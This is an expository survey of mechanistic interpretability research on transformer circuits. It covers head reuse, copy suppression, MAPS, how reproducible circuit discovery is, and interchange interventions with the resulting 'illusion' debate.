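The greater-than circuit, which had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, did best here. Even in its ten worst cases, it gave the same top answer as the model. Those cases were also predictable, since they paired a late starting year such as 1694, which few two-digit endings can follow, with a replacement year such as 1601, which almost any ending can follow.

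Researchers can calculate how many samples they need to find worst cases. With 1,282 independent random pairs, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper limit on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only prompts of the kind sampled, so it would not apply to sentences that repeat both names.

### The same heads in a second task

The label "name mover" implies that a head handles names. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether such heads also work on colours. They first found a similar name circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They then gave the model prompts that described, for example, a table holding a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked what colour the pencil was. Each prompt began with one worked example. The model always answered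 with one of the three colours, but gave the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching found many of the same heads in both tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the second "pencil", as they do to the second "Tom". Mover heads then attend to a colour and raise its logit, and the most important of them, including 15.14 and 16.15, also copy names in the name task. The tasks differ mainly in the step between these two, because the repeated name is the one to avoid while the repeated object is the one to look up. The colour task relies on "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. They collect "pencil" and "colour" from the question and direct the movers' attention. When Merullo and colleagues stopped three of these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left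 it at 49.9%.

Among the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two tasks shared 25 of 32, or 78%. The percentage depends on the cut-off, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Not all tasks share heads, however. In GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit.

The researchers also tested whether the inhibition heads could direct the movers in the colour task. Without intervention, these heads spread their signal over all the colours on the table and the answer to the worked example, which didn't help the model choose between them. The researchers then made four heads act as they do in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name circuit. Since the researchers supplied a signal that the model had failed to produce, this doesn't show how the model answers colour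 questions unaided. But it is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to movers works the same way for colours as for names, and that "mover" is a better label than "name mover".

### How head 10.7 got its new description

In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, which seemed to make it an opponent of the name movers. McDougall and colleagues looked beyond name sentences, at ordinary web text, and sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head had most effect. These tokens account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, three conditions held together:

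1. One of the ten tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly had already appeared in the text.
2. That earlier appearance was among the two tokens to which 10.7 attended most.
3. The same token was among the ten whose logits 10.7 lowered most.

After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers called this copy suppression.

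This explains the head's behaviour in the name task. Name movers in the layer below have already made "Ann" a more likely prediction, and "Ann" is in the sentence, so 10.7 lowers it. If so, removing the name movers should leave 10.7 with less to suppress. It did, and the reduced opposition from 10.7 and the other negative head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed. On random repeated tokens, where names play no part, 10.7 also opposed induction more strongly than any other head in the model.

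The head's weights are consistent with this. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that 10.7 suppresses most. The tokens it suppresses least are mainly function words, such as "of" and "that".

### What the 76.9% measures

To estimate how much of the head's work copy suppression covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its direct contribution to the logits. They kept what the head takes from the 5% of tokens in the text that earlier layers predict most strongly, and averaged the rest. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. Then they calculated

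$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{averaged}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the restricted head. $\overline{D}_{\text{averaged}}$ is the same quantity when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution. For example, invented values of 0.023 and 0.100 give 77%. The actual figure was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head draws on gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the shortfall from 100% comes from things the head writes that copy suppression doesn't cover.

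The calculation leaves out any effect that passes through later components, though most of the head's effect on prediction error is direct. The restricted head also keeps its original attention to the surviving tokens, so the test doesn't show that earlier predictions determine how strongly it attends to them. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the attention using only how strongly earlier layers predicted each token. This recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after adjustments that included letting the head respond to related words.

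The share of head 10.7's effect that copy suppression explains can vary widely with the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's net effect on prediction error, but only 45% of the average size of the change in error on each token, whether up or down. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and many of its smaller effects disappear when it is restricted to copy suppression.

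A head that does no copy suppression could also score above zero. The same restriction preserved more than half of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 had the highest score. The 76.9% is therefore weaker evidence on its own than it looks, and the case for copy suppression depends more on its agreement with the weights, the sampled text and the self-repair result.

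Even the new description is slightly too narrow. When head 10.7 strongly suppressed the token it attended to but suppressed another token more, that other token was a related form 90% of the time. For example, the head suppressed "prison" more than "prisons" when it attended to "prisons".

### Reading operations from the weights

If text can mislead researchers about a head, one alternative is to label it without running the model. Elhelo and Geva call their method MAPS. It multiplies the embedding of every token, $E$, by a head's combined value and output weights, $W_{VO}$, and by the unembedding matrix, $U$:

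$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Each entry of $M$ estimates how much the head raises one token's logit when it attends to another token. To test for an operation such as "country to capital", MAPS takes a list of pairs and calculates the fraction for which the second token has one of the $k$ highest values in the first token's row. For example, a head that ranks the capital in the top ten for 27 of 45 countries scores 0.6. Reversing the signs of the entries tests for suppression.

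MAPS confirmed the name movers and identified both negative heads as name suppressors. The second result fits both the old and new labels for head 10.7, because the test contains only names. Like the name movers, the negative heads also passed MAPS's tests for many other operations. In GPT-2 medium, many of the movers that Merullo and colleagues found also turn a country into its capital or a year into the next one.

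Whether a head copies names also depends on the prompt. From its weights, MAPS gave head 8.11 in GPT-2 small, which is not part of the original circuit, a score of 0.88 for copying names. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted that name 23% of the time. In a list where each name is followed by itself, it did so 92% of the time. The head gives the name different amounts of attention in the two prompts, and MAPS doesn't use the query and key weights that determine attention. MAPS also can't detect operations that pairs of single tokens cannot express, so it can't check the claim that S-inhibition heads pass on a position.

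Removal tests show that the scores still identify heads the model uses. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the 150 heads with the highest name-copying scores cut accuracy at repeating names from 100% to 24% but did not lower accuracy on two control tasks. Zeroing 150 random heads had no effect.

### Further training and other models

A head can also lose its role during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the name task as Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to do the task.

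Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the steps of the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At each checkpoint, they found the heads that passed the test for a role, removed those heads' contribution to the next step, and divided the effect by the effect of removing the contributions of all heads that could feed into that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, so for this task the description of the steps stayed accurate for longer than any list of heads.

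Only the smallest of these models' circuits lacked duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression helps with the name task in Pythia but hurts in GPT-2 small. Both names are already likely when the Pythia heads act, and the heads make "Tom", the name that occurs more often, less likely. The negative head that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium also makes "Tom" less likely, and it mattered more than any other head in their patching experiments. Describing head 10.7 as opposing the right answer would have led to the wrong prediction for Pythia and GPT-2 medium, whereas copy suppression can help or hurt, depending on which name earlier layers favour.

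All the Pythia models share a training set and a basic design, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Comparing heads across models also requires deciding what counts as the same head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible senses: the same function, the same time of appearance in training, the same position, the same connections to other parts, or a similar place in the space of weights. For each of four Pythia sizes, he compared nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Heads that attend to the preceding token consistently appeared at around 1,000 steps, but their positions varied more. He measured only attention, so we don't know whether these heads have the same function. A result about head 9.9 applies to one set of weights, and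 only a description of what the head does could carry over to another model.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

A single explanation may not cover even the cases it was based on. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They searched automatically for a circuit in each task and in an even mixture of the two, then measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

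| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful as the separate ones, and only 2% of its connections appeared in neither. A researcher who assumed the mixture was a single task would have seen a high faithfulness score and no sign that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

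Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. For example, they varied the number of people in the name task or replaced the names with letters, and tested whether a circuit found on one version remained faithful on another. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of name-task versions had circuits that transferred both ways.

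This is strong evidence that a circuit found on one version is often an incomplete account of the task, but weaker evidence that the model uses a different method for each version. Circuits that failed in both directions still had a median overlap of 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit), compared with 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. The sentences with two mentions of "Ann" also show that a circuit can misrepresent the model because it lacks ten connections, even when the heads are the same. The transfer test counts only scores that are too low as failures, so the original name circuit would have passed even though it preferred "Ann" more strongly than the model did on those sentences.

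To address this, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each, then searched for a circuit in each group. The grouping largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, and in four of those pairs, different circuits clearly covered different versions. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

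## Repeating circuit discovery with different settings

Rai and colleagues found that a circuit can change with the prompts. It can also change when a second researcher analyses the same behaviour in the same model with the same prompts. Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit largely by hand, but most researchers now search with software that treats the model as a graph, in which each edge carries one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. The software estimates how much each edge matters and keeps a subset. Two competent researchers can make different choices about how to make the estimate, what to put in place of the removed edges, how to score the output and how many edges to keep.

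Researchers usually compare the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, as Rai and colleagues did. This is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, therefore have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%, rather than 50%.

Low overlap between circuits may result from a noisy search or a poor circuit. The behaviour may also be non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence and criteria allow more than one explanation and no amount of extra data would narrow them to one.

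### Exact explanations of tiny networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. The networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, each of 85 circuits got every answer right on its own. The paper also found an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

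A neuron from another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. To read a neuron as a gate, the analyst has to choose a cut-off and count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. Two cut-offs work for this neuron:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

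With the lower cut-off the neuron computes "not both", and with the higher one it computes "neither". The same is true of a second neuron in the same layer. One analyst can therefore call the first neuron "not both" and the second "neither", while another does the reverse. In either case, the later neurons can compute whether exactly one input is 1, which is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. Together with the options for the later neurons, this gives the circuit 24 readings.

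Part of the ambiguity comes from describing each neuron as a logic gate. Both neurons become less active as more of the inputs are 1, and describing them this way requires no cut-off. But a better way to describe neurons would not reduce the number of circuits, which was 59 in this network.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but multiple explanations remained. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

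They point out that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. But if the claim is that a particular neuron computes "neither", a different reading of that neuron contradicts it. Still, XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so getting them all right rules out few circuits. Language tasks constrain a circuit far more, although language models also contain far more candidate circuits.

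### Two circuits for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a search to find a small set of edges that could complete the name task with every other edge set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in the two circuits combined.

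Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits overlap only slightly more than chance would predict. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The ordinary search therefore finds some of the same edges in different runs, though most of them aren't necessary.

Low overlap in edges could mean that the two circuits use the same components but connect them differently. Chen and colleagues counted components instead of edges and found an overlap of 64.2%. However, each circuit included around 70% of the model's components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%, so the figure is weak evidence for a shared set of components.

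Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge circuit that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, and from that head to the output. No edge feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to every position. "Tom" occurs twice in the sentence and "Ann" once, so the head would lower Tom's logit more and leave Ann ahead.

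If that is how the circuit works, it solves the task by a method the intact model does not use, since 10.7 normally makes the right answer less likely. Chen and colleagues infer from their results that several circuits for the task are active when the model runs normally. A circuit's accuracy in isolation can't establish this, because it shows only that the circuit's edges are sufficient when all other edges are ablated.

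In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the edges form a single chain, so removing any one of them should block it.

### Why there should be so many circuits

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that alternative circuits should be common in large models. As a toy example, suppose a model has ten edges, each of which changes one logit by between −1 and 1, and suppose the changes add together. There are 252 ways to choose a circuit of five edges, and each circuit changes the logit by a total between −5 and 5. Dividing that range into boxes 0.1 wide takes at most 101 boxes. Since there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box, so their outputs differ by no more than 0.1.

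In general, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the model's $E$ edges, and the number of boxes is at most

$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

where $B$ is the largest effect of any edge, $\delta$ is the width of a box and $D$ is the number of outputs compared, counting every logit on every prompt. When the circuits outnumber the boxes, two of them must give nearly the same outputs. When they outnumber the boxes by enough, some box must hold two circuits with little overlap.

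The argument assumes that the effects of edges add up, at least approximately, which ignores the normalisation steps in a real transformer. It also assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close enough to the full model's to keep its top answer. This second assumption matters because the counting shows only that two circuits resemble each other, which could also be true of two equally useless circuits.

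The guarantee also weakens quickly as the task grows. If a match in the toy model requires agreement on two outputs instead of one, there are up to $101^2=10{,}201$ boxes for the same 252 circuits, so no two circuits have to share a box. A real model has far more circuits, but each extra prompt multiplies the number of boxes again. The theorem makes low-overlap circuits unsurprising, but the evidence that they exist in GPT-2 comes from the search.

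### Noise in the scores

Some of the variation between circuits comes from how edges' effects are measured. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact calculation is too slow for most circuit searches, so researchers usually estimate effects from gradients. With one common gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

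A gradient-based search was rerun on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in which some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Across three tasks and three models, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The overlap was 79–80% with new prompts of the same kind or with reworded prompts.

Many of these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so their instability is weak evidence of how much good circuits would vary. On average, the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven combinations of settings produced circuits of between 3 and 12 edges, and these gave a different answer from the model on 69–82% of inputs.

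Méloux and colleagues are cautious about why the results are unstable. A behaviour might have several equally good circuits, but too little data or a crude estimate would also produce unstable results. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 80%.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. The models read five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and then had to predict the target, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, from rarer to very common, and a fifth mixed the bands. They ran circuit discovery three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from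 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits were found with ACDC, which goes through the edges one by one and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the model's output. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

From the lists of edges alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words with different circuits. In the larger models, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37–56%, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more. In the largest model, only 15% of all the edges found appeared in every condition.

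Tests of function did not support that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. If those extra edges were specialised, they should have improved accuracy mainly on words from that band. But the gain on other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on their own band. The extra edges were also unstable, with about nine in ten appearing in only one of the three runs.

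The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest recovery in the largest model. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. However, a circuit can work without some of the edges in this larger set.

Familiar types of heads recurred much more reliably than edges. In the one-billion-parameter model, every head that the researchers classified as an induction head appeared in all conditions, as did seven of the eight in the 410-million-parameter model. The edges found in only one band often involved heads that attend mostly to the first token or spread their attention widely. A second analyst would probably report the same induction heads but many edges that the first did not.

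To check whether their tests would have detected specialisation if it existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the recall, so the two rules clearly used different parts. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, in contrast to the 81–97% for frequency bands.

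Another 75 circuits, for choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results. They had different edges but transferred well, and the majority core recovered nearly all of their accuracy. Majority voting across repeated runs within a band also helped, raising accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Thousands of analyses of the name task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) treats circuit discovery like an audit, and varies the method instead of the words. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a filed explanation is of little use if a second auditor with the same tools would file a different one.

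Mahale combined different search objectives, ablations, ways of corrupting prompts, output metrics, size thresholds, prompt formats and samples of prompts, all taken from published software. This produced 15,840 analyses of the name task in GPT-2 small, but in just over half of them no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program wrote a short statement describing it. In the main analysis, the program classified each circuit by whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

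The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five say "early layers", four say "late layers" and one says "middle layers". Then

$$F = 1-\frac{5\cdot4+4\cdot3+1\cdot0}{10\cdot9}\approx 0.64$$

and two of these analysts would disagree 64% of the time. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

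Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a statement only if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of defensible analyses support it, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even with a tolerance of 20%, the leading statement would have needed support from 80% of the analyses. Requiring everyone to use the same output metric, the choice that mattered most, would still have left a flip rate of 59.4%.

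Circuit size caused much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and all those with 5,000 or more led to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Mahale treats "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory, but the name circuit runs from layer 0 to layer 11. A tiny circuit that includes its late layers and a huge one that includes most of its early layers could both be partly right.

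The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. At matched sizes, discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random ones. Discovery therefore recovers something real about the model, though two analysts who agree on the size would still give different statements more than a quarter of the time. When all sizes are pooled, random circuits look more consistent than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and always gets the same statement.

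The median pair of circuits in this study shared 4% of its edges, but low overlap doesn't always mean that two analyses identified different parts of the network. It can also result from a difference in circuit size. In 18% of all pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 10,000, so their overlap cannot exceed 0.1% even if the larger contains the smaller.

### Why the two studies disagree

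Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that circuits with different edges are functionally interchangeable. Mahale tested this on the name task by checking whether two circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. Their verdicts matched 60.3% of the time. Circuits with unrelated mistakes would also match fairly often, so Mahale corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

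where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, here about 59.7%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It came to 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

| | Copying study | Name-completion study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What changed between circuits | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Search objective, ablation, metric, size and more |
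| Average accuracy of circuits | 88–96% in the four larger models | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Main test of function | Accuracy on another condition's prompts | Right and wrong on the same prompts, corrected for chance |

The accuracy of the circuits probably explains most of the conflict. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names, so they can't be interchangeable ways of doing the task.

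The search methods contributed to this. Mahale used gradient-based searches, which rank edges separately and may keep a set of edges that do not work together. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one such method on the copying task. In the four larger models, its circuits gave the correct answer on 2–15% of prompts, while ACDC circuits of the same size did so on 88–96%.

The measures of function also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the larger models were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree in this way on $0.88^2+0.12^2\approx 79\%$ of prompts, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The copying circuits therefore agreed about as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated, so their kappa might also be close to zero.

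A low kappa means different things in the two studies. Copying circuits are right on most prompts, so they do the same job even if their occasional errors have nothing in common. Name circuits that are right half the time share hardly any behaviour if their kappa is near zero. Mahale found low kappas at every circuit size, including among the largest, most accurate circuits, so accuracy alone doesn't explain them. But high accuracy does make a low kappa weaker evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms.

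A fairer test would repeat Mahale's comparison using only circuits that reproduce most of the model's accuracy, and would measure how well each does on sentences that the others got right. Until then, the evidence suggests that circuits are interchangeable for simple tasks when they are found with one reliable search method, but it doesn't show that any published method with any defensible settings will lead to the same account. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160M, which would at least add a second model.

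### Overlap created by the comparison

High overlap can also mislead. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a model trained with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, and the two lists overlapped by 67%.

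However, many heads had exactly the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 3%. For example, if the same 50 heads tied for ten places in each model, numerical order would pick the same ten both times, an overlap of 100%. With random picks, the models would share about two of the 18 different heads chosen, an overlap of 11%.

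These were two different models, so the 3% doesn't show that repeated analyses of one model disagree. Sheng and Fu tested that separately by extracting a circuit from the same model twice and comparing the ten most important groups of connections. The overlap was 78–80%, close to the 80% threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggested for individual edges rather than groups. In the sparse model, though, random selections of the same size overlapped by 75–77%, so the high overlap came almost entirely from having so few groups to choose from. Mahale's circuits overlapped by only 14% on average, but for circuits of typical size that is about 45 times the overlap expected by chance.

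Sheng and Fu also tested components that appeared in the circuit for a proof that combines several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. When they removed these components from the sparse model, accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%. This is good evidence that the removed set matters for combined proofs, even if a search could have returned a different set.

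The tie-breaking result is also a problem for Mahale's filing criterion, which measures only how many analyses agree. If every analyst used software that broke ties in numerical order, their analyses could agree on a list of heads because of the numbering, and the list would still meet the criterion.

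## Swapping activations to test what a component represents

Researchers can agree that a component belongs in a circuit but disagree about what information it carries. To test a claim about that information, they write down a small algorithm with named variables and specify which part of the network they think holds each one. They then copy a part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

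### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network reads four numbers and must output whether two comparisons give the same result. One possible algorithm sets $L$ to true if the first two numbers are equal, sets $R$ to true if the last two are equal, and answers yes if $L$ and $R$ match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) construct a small network that implements this algorithm in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, with one pair of neurons holding $L$ and another pair holding $R$.

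| Input | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 1, 0, 1 | True | False | No |
| B: 1, 0, 1, 1 | False | True | No |
| A, with $L$ copied from B | False | False | Yes |

The last row is an interchange intervention. The network answers no on both inputs, but if the first pair of neurons holds $L$, copying their activations from B into A should make it answer yes. If those neurons held the final answer instead, the answer would stay no. Ordinary activation patching tests whether the output changes, while an interchange intervention tests whether it changes to the answer the algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' activations with ones from sentences with the names in the opposite order, and GPT-2 small switched from "Ann" to "Tom".

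If the network and the algorithm agree under every such change, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

where $N_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. For that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

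Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Suppose that, for 100 swaps, the algorithm predicts a new answer for 50 and no change for the rest. If the network gives the predicted new answer in 40 of the first 50 and keeps its old answer in 46 of the other 50, interchange accuracy is 86%. Swapping at a location with no effect on the output would score 50%, because the answer would never change, so the baseline for the 86% is 50% rather than zero.

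An activation can score well above that baseline even if it holds a different variable from the one being tested. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "($p$ and $q$) or $r$". They tested whether the activation at one location in layer 7 held the final answer, and interchange accuracy was about 78%. They then grouped the inputs by which pairs they could swap successfully. One group consisted mainly of inputs where $p$ and $q$ were not both true, which makes the final answer the same as $r$.

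A location that held only $r$ would be expected to score about this well. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are independent and each is true half the time, the swap fails only when $r$ is false in the source and "$p$ and $q$" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. That happens with probability

$$\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

which gives an interchange accuracy of 81%. A researcher who reported only the overall score might have concluded that the location held a noisy version of the answer.

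### Searching for a direction to swap

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often swap only part of an activation. If $v$ is a direction of unit length, they replace the activation $a_A$ on input A with

$$a_A + (v\cdot a_B - v\cdot a_A)\,v$$

which takes the amount of $v$ from input B and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. To find $v$, they use a method called distributed alignment search. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until the outputs after swapping match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The same method can search for several directions at once, which together form a subspace.

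This search can find a direction that has the desired effect but that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

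The direction $v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0)$ combines the disconnected and dormant neurons. Swapping along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The swap succeeds as if $v$ carried the input, although the neuron that does carry it hasn't changed. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the dormant neuron.

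Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They searched for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, then swapped activations along it between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. They did this in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter, and in the residual stream just after it, which already includes the output of the S-inhibition heads.

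The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. The residual stream has no disconnected subspace, so there the researchers removed whatever the name mover heads' queries cannot read.

| Activation swapped | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
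| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now scores the wrong name above the right one. Swapping the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, while swapping one direction within it nearly halved that lead. Most of the single direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which the MLP's output weights don't pass on. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, so it is much better evidence of how the model carries the position.

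### The dispute over "illusions"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks distribute information across directions. They also argue that a direction both sides accept can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. When they applied this test to the third neuron in the three-neuron network and repeated the swap from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

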